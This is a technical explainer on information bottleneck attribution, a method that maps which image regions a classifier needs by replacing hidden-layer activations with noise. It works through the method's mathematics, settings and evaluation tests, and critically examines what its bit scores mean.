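# Information bottleneck attribution: explaining a prediction by adding noise to hidden layers

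## What is information bottleneck attribution, and which ideas is it built from?

Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) explains a single prediction of a trained neural network. It replaces as much of a hidden layer as possible with random noise while the network still gives the target answer, then calculates, in bits, how much information from each part of the input passed through the noise. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Restricting the Flow*, a paper on image classifiers.

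Schulz and colleagues first illustrate the method with a photograph of monkeys and a tree, classified by VGG-16, an image network with 16 layers of weights. They added noise partway through the network, with a separate noise level for each activation. An optimiser raised the noise wherever the network could still predict the right class without that activation. They then measured how much information remained at each location and overlaid the result on the photograph. Up to 3 bits per pixel remained on the monkeys' faces and close to zero on the tree, so they conclude that VGG-16 does not need the tree to get the class right.

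### Attribution maps

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines attribution as giving each input feature, here each pixel, a number for its contribution to one chosen output of the network. These numbers, arranged in the shape of the input, form an attribution map, usually shown as a heat map over the picture.

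Nobody can check such a map against a correct one. If we already knew what mattered to the network, we would not need to estimate it, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose, as in an example from Schulz and colleagues, that a map for a photograph of a locomotive highlights the rails. The method may have failed, or the network may recognise trains by their tracks, and we cannot tell which from the map alone.

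"Contribution" also has more than one meaning, even in a fully transparent model. Ancona and colleagues imagine a formula that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. An extra dollar adds more in the second investment. But if someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from the first. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. IBA's scores instead measure how much information from a region still gets through when the noise is about as strong as it can be without spoiling the prediction.

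Unsurprisingly, when Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) ran several methods on the same prediction in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, they got substantially different maps. People are poor judges of which map is right, since they tend to prefer the one that matches their expectations. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that a plain edge detector, which has no access to the network, produces images strikingly similar to some methods' maps.

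One way to tie a score to the network's behaviour is to change the input and measure the effect. The simplest version slides a grey square across the image and records how far the class probability falls at each position. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) dims random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability the network gives the masked image. In one photograph of sheep, the classifier ResNet-50 had also found a cow, and the RISE map traced that prediction to the black sheep. The results depend on how much is hidden at once. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the map centred on the main subject only when the grey squares were large. IBA is also a perturbation method, but it perturbs a hidden layer, whereas its nearest rivals optimise a mask over the pixels.

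### Feature maps, receptive fields and tokens

VGG-16 is a convolutional network, in which each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output. This produces a grid of activations called a feature map, with one number per filter at every position. Each filter's numbers form one channel. In VGG-16, Schulz and colleagues insert the noise at a layer where the feature map of a 224 by 224 pixel image has 28 by 28 positions and 512 channels.

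The grid keeps the layout of the image, so positions at its top left correspond to the top left of the image. IBA relies on this when it sums the scores over the channels and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Each position then covers about 8 by 8 pixels of the heat map, but its activations depend on a patch of up to 60 by 60 pixels of the image. This patch is the position's receptive field, and it grows with each further layer. A sharp-looking spot on the heat map can therefore get its score from parts of the image some distance away.

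Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models, work on tokens instead. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a small square of an image, represented as a list of numbers. Each layer updates a token's numbers using its own and those of other tokens, near or far, so a hidden position soon carries information from well outside its own token. Zhang and colleagues point out that enlarging a hidden layer's scores to the input's size is valid only where the feature maps keep their spatial correspondence with the input.

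### Entropy, mutual information and noise

A score in bits needs a definition of information. Take an activation R that can only be 0 or 1 and takes each value on half of all inputs. Its entropy, the uncertainty about its value before anyone looks, is

H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r) = 1 bit.

Now add noise. One time in five, a fresh coin toss replaces the activation, and the next layer receives the result, Z, with no sign of whether a replacement took place. Z agrees with R 90% of the time, because 80% of the values pass untouched and half of the coin tosses happen to match. Someone who sees Z = 1 can therefore be 90% sure that R was 1, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Mutual information is the amount by which the uncertainty has shrunk:

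I[R;Z] = H(R) − H(R|Z) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

If coin tosses replace half of the values, Z agrees with R only 75% of the time and the mutual information falls to 0.19 bits. If they replace all of the values, it falls to zero. Z is half zeros and half ones in all of these cases, but the noise weakens or removes its link to R, because a given value of Z could have come from either value of R.

The KL divergence gives the same quantity by another route. It measures how far a distribution P lies from a distribution Q:

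D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q).

When R is 1, and one toss in five interferes, Z is 1 with probability 0.9. Over all inputs, Z is 1 with probability 0.5. The divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), which again comes to 0.53 bits. In general, mutual information is the average of this divergence over the values of R:

I[R;Z] = E_R[ D_KL( P(Z|R) ‖ P(Z) ) ].

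IBA starts from this second form. Its activations take continuous values and its noise is Gaussian, but the principle carries over. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, worth 1.44 bits.)

### The information bottleneck

Mutual information measures how much of a signal gets through, regardless of whether it is relevant. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, added a second variable that defines what is relevant. In one of their examples, a transcript of speech has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so someone who cares only about the words can discard most of the recording without losing anything they need. Someone who wants to identify the speaker needs other parts of the sound.

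Call the signal X, the thing to predict Y, and the compressed version of the signal Z. In the notation that IBA uses, the best Z is the one that achieves

max I[Y;Z] − β I[X;Z].

The first term measures how much information Z carries about Y. The second subtracts the information Z keeps from X, multiplied by the trade-off weight β. Tishby and colleagues wrote the objective the other way round, as the minimum of I[X;Z] − β I[Y;Z]. The trade-off is the same, but a large β preserves detail in their version and discards it in the one above. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) attributes the switch to Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. Schulz and colleagues follow the later convention, so a larger β means more noise in IBA.

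The objective is easy to write down and hard to compute. I[X;Z] involves P(Z), the distribution of the compressed signal over all possible inputs, and outside a few special cases nobody can work that out exactly. Alemi and colleagues get around the problem with a variational approximation, which means that they put a manageable distribution in the place of an unknown one. For P(Z) they substitute a fixed Gaussian, r(Z). Because a KL divergence is never negative, the average of D_KL(P(Z|X)‖r(Z)) is at least as large as the true mutual information, so a poor choice of r can only make the estimate too high. For P(Y|Z) they substitute the output of a neural network, q(Y|Z), which in turn gives a lower bound on I[Y;Z]. Ordinary training can then minimise the following loss, averaged over the training examples:

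loss = E[ −log q(y|z) ] + β D_KL( P(Z|x) ‖ r(Z) ).

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the right label a high probability. The second term penalizes the information that passes through the noisy layer.

Alemi and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits in this way, and its error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for a similar network without the bottleneck. When they raised β above roughly 0.01, the error rate rose sharply. At that point the bottleneck let through less than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, the amount of information needed to tell ten digits apart.

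### What IBA changes

In that experiment the bottleneck was part of the network from the start. The layers on either side of it learned together, over the whole dataset, and the purpose was a better classifier. Schulz and colleagues take a classifier whose training is over and keep all its weights fixed. They insert the bottleneck after a hidden layer, so that the layer's activations R play the part of X, and mix each activation with Gaussian noise ε:

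Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε.

The mask λ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every activation, where 1 keeps the activation unchanged and 0 replaces it entirely with noise. The noise has the same mean and variance as the activation it replaces, because the later layers were trained only on inputs with those statistics. The coin tosses above likewise had the same share of ones as the signal.

The optimiser changes only the mask. In the main version, the Per-Sample Bottleneck, it fits a mask from scratch for each input. A second version, the Readout Bottleneck, trains another network to predict the mask. The loss is again cross-entropy for the target class plus β times an estimate of the information that passes through.

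The result explains the network's prediction because the weights are fixed. A network trained with a bottleneck can adapt to the noise and learn which details are dispensable across thousands of images. A finished network cannot adapt, so if adding noise to the activations for one region of a photograph leaves the prediction intact, the network as it stands can do without those activations in that photograph. Schulz and colleagues similarly distinguish their method from the noise routinely added during training to prevent overfitting, which does not depend on the input and so yields no map.

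### How researchers test attribution maps

Without a correct map to compare against, researchers rely on indirect tests. Some try to measure faithfulness, which is how closely a map reflects what the network uses. Others measure localisation, which is how many of the high scores fall inside a human-drawn outline of the object.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion tests. Deletion blanks out pixels from the highest score to the lowest and tracks the class probability. A steep fall gives a small area under the curve, which indicates a better map. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Schulz and colleagues use a similar test, which they call degradation. They remove square tiles, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measure the area between the two curves.

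Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), from Hooker and colleagues, blanks out the top-scored pixels in every training and test image and trains a new network on the altered images. A better map should cause a larger drop in accuracy. They justify the retraining with a control experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Removing 90% of the pixels at random cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Much of the drop in a deletion test may therefore occur because the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on. However, the retrained network is no longer the one that the map explains, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

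To measure Sensitivity-n, Ancona and colleagues set n randomly chosen pixels to zero and compare the sum of those pixels' scores with the drop in the network's output. They do this for a hundred random sets per image and report the correlation between the two, for values of n from one pixel to about 80% of the image.

Confidence drop and increase, defined in *Grad-CAM++* (2017), measure how the network's confidence changes when it is given only the highlighted parts of the image. A fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a drop of 50%, and the increase is the share of images on which confidence rises. Neither measure penalises a map for highlighting too much. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built a fake map that keeps the whole image except the top-left pixel. On VGG-16 its average drop was 0.15%, while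 the best real method they compared had an average drop of 26.13%.

The weight randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the maps before and after. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation, a widely used method, failed in this way. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since the test is, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy.

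Bounding boxes are rectangles that people have drawn around the objects in a photograph. If the box contains n pixels, Schulz and colleagues take the n highest-scoring pixels of the map and report the share that falls inside the box. Petsiuk and colleagues also use a cruder test, the pointing game, which checks only whether the single highest-scoring point falls inside. Both measure localisation, and they can give a faithful map a low score. If a network recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a map that correctly marks the road scores lower.

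## How does the method choose how much noise to add?

The Per-Sample Bottleneck sets the noise levels by gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks. It starts with almost no noise. In each of ten steps, it calculates whether slightly more noise in each activation would raise or lower a loss, and changes the mask accordingly. Schulz and colleagues insert the bottleneck after layer conv4_1 in VGG-16 and after conv3_4 in ResNet-50. At both places the feature map has 28 × 28 positions and 512 channels, so the mask has 401,408 numbers.

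### Measuring the normal range of each activation

The noise has to resemble the activations it replaces, so the method first needs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every activation. The user estimates these by running a large sample of images through the network. The PyTorch documentation for IBA lists a default of 10,000 images, while the worked example in the README uses 5,000. The software updates a running mean and variance after each batch, so it doesn't have to store the activations. The user can reuse the same estimates for every image until further training changes the network's activations.

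Some activations hardly vary, so their σ is close to zero. KL divergence measures a deviation relative to σ, so even a trivial deviation in these activations would get a very large score. The software therefore treats any σ below 0.01 as 0.01. It also looks for activations that are zero on at least 99% of the sample images, which are common after layers that turn negative values into zeros. According to the TensorFlow documentation for IBA, the method sets these activations to zero and counts no information for them.

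### Why the signal shrinks as the noise grows

The mixing formula, Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε, weakens the signal R as it strengthens the noise ε. This keeps the values passed to later layers close to the range those layers were trained on. Adding noise to an unchanged R would be simpler, but the noise would have to be much larger than the signal to hide it, which would push the values far outside that range. For example, suppose an activation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the dataset, and a value of 2 for the image being explained. With λ = 0.25, the signal contributes 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.75. To hide the value equally well by addition alone, the noise would need a standard deviation of 3. The activation's standard deviation across the dataset would then be more than three times its normal value, whereas with the mixture it is 0.79, slightly below normal.

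Between λ = 0 and λ = 1, the mixture matches the activation's normal mean and variance only approximately. If λ is the same for every image, the variance falls to half its normal value at λ = 0.5. Schulz and colleagues point out that the mask and R both depend on the image, so they can be correlated, which can also shift the mean of Z. The method also draws the noise for each activation independently, whereas neighbouring activations in a real feature map tend to rise and fall together. A feature map made entirely of noise therefore still differs from the later layers' usual input, even though each number in it is within its normal range.

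### The loss

The optimiser looks for the mask that minimises

L = L_CE + β L_I.

L_CE is the cross-entropy, −log p(target), where p(target) is the probability that the network gives the target class when it receives Z in place of R. The user chooses the target, which can be the predicted class, the correct class, or any other class whose evidence the user wants to see. The TensorFlow version also accepts other losses, so it can explain regression models and models trained without labels.

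L_I estimates how much information gets through the noise. For each activation it takes the KL divergence between two normal distributions, the one that Z follows for this image and the one that pure noise would follow:

L_I = Σ D_KL( P(Z|R) ‖ N(μ, σ²) ), summed over all positions and channels.

Where the mask is fully closed, the two distributions are identical and the term is zero. The KL divergence between two normal distributions has an exact formula, so calculating it requires no sampling.

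L_I adds up about 400,000 terms, so it is usually several orders of magnitude larger than the cross-entropy. To compensate, Schulz and colleagues set β = 10/k, where k is the number of activations. For k = 401,408, β is about 0.000025. The software's loss is the cross-entropy plus β times the *average* information per activation. The average already includes the division by k, so the default is β = 10. A user who entered the paper's 10/k in the software would divide by k twice and get almost no noise.

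For ResNet-50, Schulz and colleagues measured an average L_I of 2.5 per activation with the initial mask, which adds 25 to the loss at β = 10/k. The cross-entropy is only about 0.1 if the network gives the target a probability of 90%, so at first the optimiser can reduce the loss far more by adding noise than by improving the prediction. After optimisation, the average L_I was 0.098, which adds about 1 to the loss.

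### From an open mask to a closed one in ten steps

Every λ has to stay between 0 and 1, but gradient descent can push a number past either limit. Instead of adjusting λ directly and cutting it off at the limits, the optimiser adjusts another number, α, which can take any value. The sigmoid function converts it:

λ = sigmoid(α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α)).

Every α starts at 5, which makes λ about 0.993 and leaves the activations almost unchanged. With this initial mask, ResNet-50's top prediction was correct 76.0% of the time in tests, the same as without a bottleneck. The optimiser therefore starts from the network's normal behaviour and removes what information it can. If it started from pure noise, it would have to find the evidence for the target while the network was receiving none.

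The optimiser adjusts λ according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. Once the computer has drawn a value for the noise ε, Z is an ordinary sum, and raising λ by a small amount changes Z by R − ε times that amount. Backpropagation then gives the effect on the cross-entropy. This effect depends on the particular noise drawn, so the method makes ten copies of the image, adds different noise to each and averages the results.

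The method optimises α using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. The learning rate is 1, which would be far too high for training most networks. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so an α whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about 1 per step, however small the gradient is. Ten steps can therefore take α from 5 to about −5, which lowers λ from 0.993 to 0.007. If α started at 10, ten steps would only lower λ to about 0.5.

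Each heat map takes 100 runs of the network, from ten steps with ten copies each. Schulz and colleagues compare this with the computation needed for SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over many noisy versions of the input. They chose their settings with a grid search over learning rates from 0.03 to 10, 1 to 100 steps, and 1 to 30 copies. They kept the combination that scored best on the degradation test, which removes image tiles in order of relevance. The other methods ran with the settings their inventors had suggested, so IBA had some advantage on that test.

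After the ten steps, the network usually gives the target a probability close to 1, often higher than it gave for the untouched image. Across the ResNet-50 test images, the share of correct top predictions rose from 76.0% to 98.4%. Accuracy rose because the optimiser was given the correct class for every image and added noise to activations that favoured other classes, so the rise does not mean the noise produced a better classifier. If a photograph shows a dog beside a cat and the target is "dog", the optimiser can lower both parts of the loss by hiding the cat. The cat then scores close to zero, even if it strongly influenced the original prediction. IBA maps show evidence for the target and have no negative scores for evidence against it.

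### Grid patterns and blurring

Without a further adjustment, the maps can show a regular grid. Many networks shrink their feature maps using operations that sometimes skip positions. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two positions at a time, so a filter that covers only one position uses one in four and ignores the rest. This happens immediately after conv3_4 in ResNet-50, on the shortcut connection that carries the feature map past the next few layers. Max pooling, which VGG-16 uses, passes on only the largest value in each square of four. An optimiser that penalises information can close the mask at the ignored positions without making the prediction worse.

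Filters that cover more positions can cause a milder version of the same problem. When a filter three positions wide moves in steps of two, some positions are covered by one placement of the filter and their neighbours by two. In a two-dimensional grid, the number is one, two or four. During backpropagation, each position adds up the gradients from all the placements that cover it, so some positions get larger gradients than others. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, an article mainly about networks that generate images, describes the resulting checkerboard patterns in gradients.

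The grid reflects something real, since the network does read some positions more than others. But this has nothing to do with what is in the picture, and moving the photograph slightly would place the grid over different details. Schulz and colleagues remove it by blurring the mask:

λ = blur(σ_s, sigmoid(α)).

The blur is Gaussian with a standard deviation σ_s of 1 position, or about 8 pixels of the image. In the paper's example from an early layer of ResNet-50, the mask has a visible grid without blurring, and a blur of 2 positions prevents it.

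The blur is part of the optimisation, and blurring the finished map would not have the same effect. If the network uses every second position in a row, an optimiser without a blur could settle on λ = 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Blurring the map afterwards would give all the positions a similar, middling score, suggesting that the noise was spread evenly. But the network made its prediction from positions with no noise, so we wouldn't know whether it could have made the same prediction with evenly spread noise.

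When the blur is inside the loop, the network receives the smooth mask at every step. Each α also affects λ at neighbouring positions, so its gradient is a weighted average over the neighbourhood. If a position the network uses becomes too noisy, the optimiser raises α there and at neighbouring positions that the network ignores. With a blur of 1 position, a single open position surrounded by closed ones gets a λ of only about 0.16, so the optimiser has to open a whole patch to let a signal through nearly intact.

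### From the mask to the heat map

The heat map shows the KL divergences from the loss, summed over the channels, rather than λ itself. The score therefore also depends on how unusual the activation is. If two activations have the same λ, the one further from its mean gets the higher score.

The software converts the sums from nats to bits and enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values smoothly between known points. Schulz and colleagues report their scores in bits per pixel, so the 64 pixels that correspond to one position share its total.

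The whole procedure, with the default settings from the PyTorch documentation for IBA, is as follows:

```
Once for each network and layer:
    run about 10,000 images through the network
    μ, σ = mean and standard deviation of every activation
    σ = max(σ, 0.01)

Once for each image and target class:
    R = activations of the layer for this image
    α = 5 for every activation
    repeat 10 times:
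        λ  = blur(sigmoid(α)), with a width of 1 position
        Z  = λR + (1 − λ)ε, for 10 separate draws of ε from N(μ, σ²)
        CE = average of −log p(target | Z) over the 10 draws
        I  = KL( P(Z|R) ‖ N(μ, σ²) ) for every activation
        adjust α by one Adam step (learning rate 1)
            to reduce CE + 10 × mean(I)
    map = sum of I over the channels, converted to bits
    enlarge map to the size of the image
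```

With the software, this takes only a few lines of code, because the user supplies just the network, the layer and a function that returns the loss. The README lists support for PyTorch 1.1 to 1.4 and TensorFlow 1.12 to 1.15, all now old versions.

### The Readout Bottleneck

A hundred runs per image are practical for a few photographs but slow for a large collection. The Readout Bottleneck does most of the computation in advance, when Schulz and colleagues train the small second network that predicts the masks.

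For each image, the method first runs the classifier without noise and collects its feature maps at five depths. In ResNet-50 these range from conv2_3, an early layer with a fine grid, to the final layer, which gives one score per class. The method resizes the maps to the grid of the bottleneck layer and stacks them, so that each position has a list of numbers from all five depths. The readout network then applies three 1 × 1 convolutions, which combine the numbers at each position without using those at neighbouring positions. The result can still reflect the wider scene, because activations from deeper layers already depend on large parts of the image.

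During training, the classifier then runs a second time with noise set by the predicted mask. The loss is the same as before, but it is averaged over the ImageNet training images, and the optimiser adjusts the weights of the readout network. After training, a new heat map needs only one run of the classifier and one of the readout network.

| Setting | Per-Sample Bottleneck | Readout Bottleneck |
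|---|---|---|
| Layer in ResNet-50 | conv3_4 | conv2_3 |
| Layer in VGG-16 | conv4_1 | conv3_1 |
| What the optimiser adjusts | the mask for one image | the weights of the readout network |
| Learning rate | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Batch | 10 noisy copies of one image | 16 different images |
| Duration | 10 steps | 10 or 20 passes through ImageNet |
| β | 10/k | 10/k |
| Width of the blur | 1 position | 1 position |

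(The main text of the paper gives 20 passes and its appendix gives 10.)

Training the Readout form takes so much computation that it is worthwhile only for explaining a large number of images. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so ten passes with two runs of the classifier per image come to roughly 26 million runs. The Per-Sample Bottleneck could explain about 256,000 images with that many runs. *IBA paper code* provides trained weights, so anyone explaining the same two classifiers can skip the training.

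Schulz and colleagues generally recommend the Per-Sample Bottleneck. It did better on their benchmarks, and it needs only the mean and variance of the feature map, which a user can estimate for another layer or network in a few thousand runs. The readout network would have to be retrained after such a switch. In their weight randomisation test, they did not retrain it after scrambling the classifier's weights, and they concede that its results there are not very informative.

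Only the Per-Sample optimiser lets the user choose a target class to explain. When in use, the readout network receives only the classifier's activations, so it cannot produce one map for "dog" and another for "cat" from the same photograph. It also cannot hide evidence against the correct class as thoroughly, because it is not given that class. With the readout network's masks at β = 10/k, the accuracy of ResNet-50's top prediction was 66.0%, ten percentage points lower than without noise.

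The Per-Sample form has its own weakness when a photograph contains several objects of the same class. Two dogs provide more evidence than the network needs to answer "dog", and since every bit of information that gets through adds to the loss, the optimiser may cover one of them with noise.

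## What do the bits measure, and what does a score near zero guarantee?

An activation's score is the KL divergence between two normal distributions. For a given image and mask, the noisy activation Z has mean λR + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ, while pure noise has mean μ and standard deviation σ.

### The score of one activation

For two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the divergence in nats is

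D_KL = ln(s₂/s₁) + (s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²) / (2s₂²) − 1/2.

Here the means differ by λ(R − μ). Write r = (R − μ)/σ for the number of standard deviations between the activation and its usual value. Then σ cancels, and

score = −ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²r²)/2 − 1/2 nats.

Zhang and colleagues derive a more general formula for their version of the method at the input. That formula reduces to this one if they compare with pure noise, as IBA does.

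When the mask is half open (λ = 0.5) and the activation lies two standard deviations from its mean (r = 2), the score is 0.693 + 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. If the activation instead equals its mean, the score is 0.32 nats, or 0.46 bits. With λ = 0.1 and r = 2, the score is only 0.03 nats. The scores below are in bits.

| Mask λ | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
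| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.993 (start) | 6.5 | 7.2 | 9.3 |

An activation at its average value still gets a positive score, because a reading with little noise rules out the other values the activation could have had. The score grows without limit as λ approaches 1, since a continuous number received without noise has infinitely many decimal places. The sigmoid keeps λ just below 1, so the score stays finite. When the mask is almost open, a typical activation's score in nats is close to α, so the score starts at about 5.

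At each noise level, the scores differ by a factor of 1.4 to 3 depending on how unusual the activation is, even though the optimiser treated the activations as equally dispensable.

The target class does not appear in the formula. It influences the score only through λ, which the optimiser sets using the target. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a weakness of the method. It also objects that a score cannot distinguish evidence for the target from evidence against it, because a KL divergence is never negative. Its example comes from an adaptation of IBA to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The map highlighted a cat's face although the subject was a dog.

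### Why the average score is an upper bound

The average score over many images is an estimate of the mutual information I[R;Z]. Schulz and colleagues substitute the noise distribution Q(Z) for the unknown P(Z), and a short proof shows why this can only raise the result. Mutual information is an average over images and over draws of the noise:

I[R;Z] = E[ log( p(z|r) / p(z) ) ].

Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm splits the average in two:

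I[R;Z] = E[ log( p(z|r) / q(z) ) ] + E[ log( q(z) / p(z) ) ].

The first part is the average of IBA's score. The second part no longer contains r, so it depends only on the overall distribution of Z, and it equals −D_KL(P(Z)‖Q(Z)). A KL divergence is never negative, so

I[R;Z] = average score − D_KL(P(Z)‖Q(Z)) ≤ average score.

(The main text of the paper prints P and Q in the subtracted term the wrong way round. The appendix has the right order.)

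The proof works for any Q. Schulz and colleagues chose a normal distribution in which all the activations are independent, because the divergence is then a sum with one term per activation, which is easy to show as a heat map. They justify the normal shape by arguing that the outputs of linear and convolutional layers tend to have it. It fits less well after a layer that turns negative values into zeros, because many activations are then exactly zero. They also concede that the activations generally aren't independent. Both errors enlarge the subtracted term, so the average score can only overestimate the information.

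The size of the overestimate depends mostly on how redundant the activations are. For a single activation with a normal distribution and λ = 0.5 on every image, the true mutual information is 0.35 nats and the average score is 0.44. If 100 activations always share the same value and each has its own noise, they amount to 100 noisy readings of one number. The true information is then ½ ln(101), or 2.3 nats, but the scores add up to 44 nats. Real feature maps are less redundant, but neighbouring positions have overlapping receptive fields, and many channels respond to similar patterns. Zhang and colleagues found that the overestimate gets worse towards the early layers, which was one of their reasons for developing InputIBA.

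### An average over images, a map of one image

The inequality holds for the average over all images, whereas a heat map shows the score for one. For a single image the score can be too low. Take the normal activation with λ = 0.5 again. Across the dataset, Z has a variance of only 0.5σ², because the mixture is narrower than pure noise. We can therefore calculate how far Z lies from its true distribution, and compare that with IBA's score:

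| | True divergence (nats) | IBA's score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Image with r = 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Image with r = 2 | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| Average over all images | 0.35 | 0.44 |

In this example, the score is too low for every activation more than about 1.3 standard deviations from its mean. These unusual activations tend to stand out on the map. Schulz and colleagues describe their scores as an upper bound on the information that each region provides for the decision. Their proof does not establish this bound for a single photograph, so a score of 3 bits per pixel for a face doesn't prove that the face contributed at most 3 bits per pixel.

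### 57,000 bits to name one of 1,000 classes

Adding up a whole map helps test what the unit refers to. For ResNet-50 at the recommended β, the average of 0.098 nats per activation comes to about 39,000 nats, or 57,000 bits, over the whole feature map. Naming the network's answer, which is one of 1,000 ImageNet classes, takes at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits.

With a stronger penalty, β = 100/k, the average falls to 0.019. That still adds up to about 11,000 bits, roughly a thousand times what is needed to identify the class. Even so, the network classifies only 42.7% of the images correctly.

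Part of the excess comes from double counting redundant activations, and part comes from the small weight the loss gives to information. At β = 10/k, a thousand nats add only 0.025 to the loss, so the optimiser keeps them if removing them would raise the cross-entropy by more than that.

But the main reason is that the layers after the bottleneck are fixed. In the digit classifier of Alemi and colleagues, the layers before the bottleneck could learn a compact code for the label, so a few bits were enough. The later layers of ResNet-50 cannot use such a code. They need patterns of activations like those they were trained on, and these patterns contain the pose of the animal, the texture of its fur and many other details that the class name leaves out. Any of this information that gets through the noise counts towards the total.

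The published averages contain a discrepancy. At the starting mask, λ is about 0.993 everywhere and r² averages 1 over the dataset, so the formula gives 5.0 nats per activation, but Schulz and colleagues report 2.500. They do not comment on the difference. The formula would give 2.500 if the noise had variance (1 − λ)σ², but the paper's mixing equation implies (1 − λ)²σ². The IBA documentation does not state which variance the software uses. For an activation one standard deviation from its mean, the paper's equation gives exactly twice the value of the alternative, so the total above may be too low by a factor of about two. This would make the gap to 10 bits even wider.

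The bits measure how much the noisy activations in the feature map reveal about the original ones, beyond what the dataset's statistics already predict. A high score on a monkey's face means that the optimiser added little noise there and that the face produced unusual activations. The score doesn't measure how much of the preserved information the later layers used to predict "monkey".

This also makes comparisons between models doubtful, although Schulz and colleagues argue that a fixed unit allows quantitative comparison of models, inputs and regions. If someone duplicates every channel of a layer and halves the weights that read it, the network computes exactly what it did before, but with the same mask every position scores twice as many bits. Comparisons within one map are reasonable, apart from the extra weight on unusual activations.

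The score also depends on the sample images used to estimate μ and σ. An activation two standard deviations from the mean on ImageNet might be only one from the mean on a set of monkey photographs where such values vary more. At λ = 0.5, its score would fall from 1.18 to 0.64 bits, even though the image and the network are the same.

### What a score of zero guarantees

Schulz and colleagues state the guarantee in two strengths. Their introduction promises that "areas with zero bits of information are not used". Where they derive the method, they say that information from such an area is not *necessary* for the prediction, and add that the network might still use it when there is no noise. Only the weaker statement follows, and it takes these steps:

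1. For an activation that varies, the formula gives zero only if λ = 0. If an area scores zero, the network received pure noise from it.
2. This noise has the same distribution whatever the image shows, so the values that replaced the area's activations held no information about them.
3. With the noise in place, the network still gave the target a high probability.
4. Therefore the rest of the feature map is enough for the prediction, at least when this area contains noise of this kind.

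The conclusion that an estimate of zero means zero information needs only the fact that a KL divergence of zero means identical distributions. It doesn't depend on the upper bound, which can fail for a single image. Elflein's blog post about the paper, *Why did my Neural Network do that?*, instead derives the conclusion from the bound, reasoning that since the method overestimates information, an estimate of zero must mean zero.

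The heat map alone does not show whether the prediction survived the noise. If β is high enough, the optimiser closes the mask everywhere, which blanks the map and removes the evidence the network needs. At β = 100/k, the top prediction was wrong for more than half of the ResNet-50 images, and a low-scoring area in those images could have contained the missing evidence. Relying on the guarantee therefore requires checking the target's probability with the noise switched on. The TensorFlow version of IBA has a function for this, restrict_flow, which lets the user run the same image with and without the noise.

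The guarantee also covers all the zero-scored areas at once, a strength that simpler methods lack. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and either is enough for the answer "dog". Sliding a grey square over the picture hides one dog at a time and barely changes the output, so both dogs could score near zero. IBA adds noise everywhere in the same run, so it cannot remove both dogs and keep the prediction unless the network can also recognise a dog from the background.

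### Scores that are small but not zero

The mask is never exactly zero, because the sigmoid's output is always positive. Ten steps can lower λ to about 0.007, where a typical activation scores about 0.00007 nats. If all 401,408 activations were at this level, their scores would still add up to 39 bits, about four times as many as are needed to identify a class.

The exceptions are activations that are nearly always zero. The software counts no information for them, even if one is strongly active in the image being explained.

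A position can look blank on the map even when λ is much higher than 0.007, a value too low for anyone to expect a network to recognise anything. Suppose λ is 0.1 in all 512 channels of a position and every activation lies one standard deviation from its mean. Each activation then scores about 0.015 nats, and the position scores 7.9 nats, or 11 bits. Spread over 64 pixels, this is 0.18 bits per pixel, which is barely visible on a colour scale that runs up to 3.

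But a filter in the next layer adds up many channels. If it adds all 512 with equal weight, and the deviations all point the same way, the signals sum to 512 × 0.1 ≈ 51. The noise is independent across channels, so it partly cancels, and its sum has a standard deviation of only 0.9 × √512 ≈ 20. The summed signal is therefore about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise, although in each channel it was much smaller than the noise.

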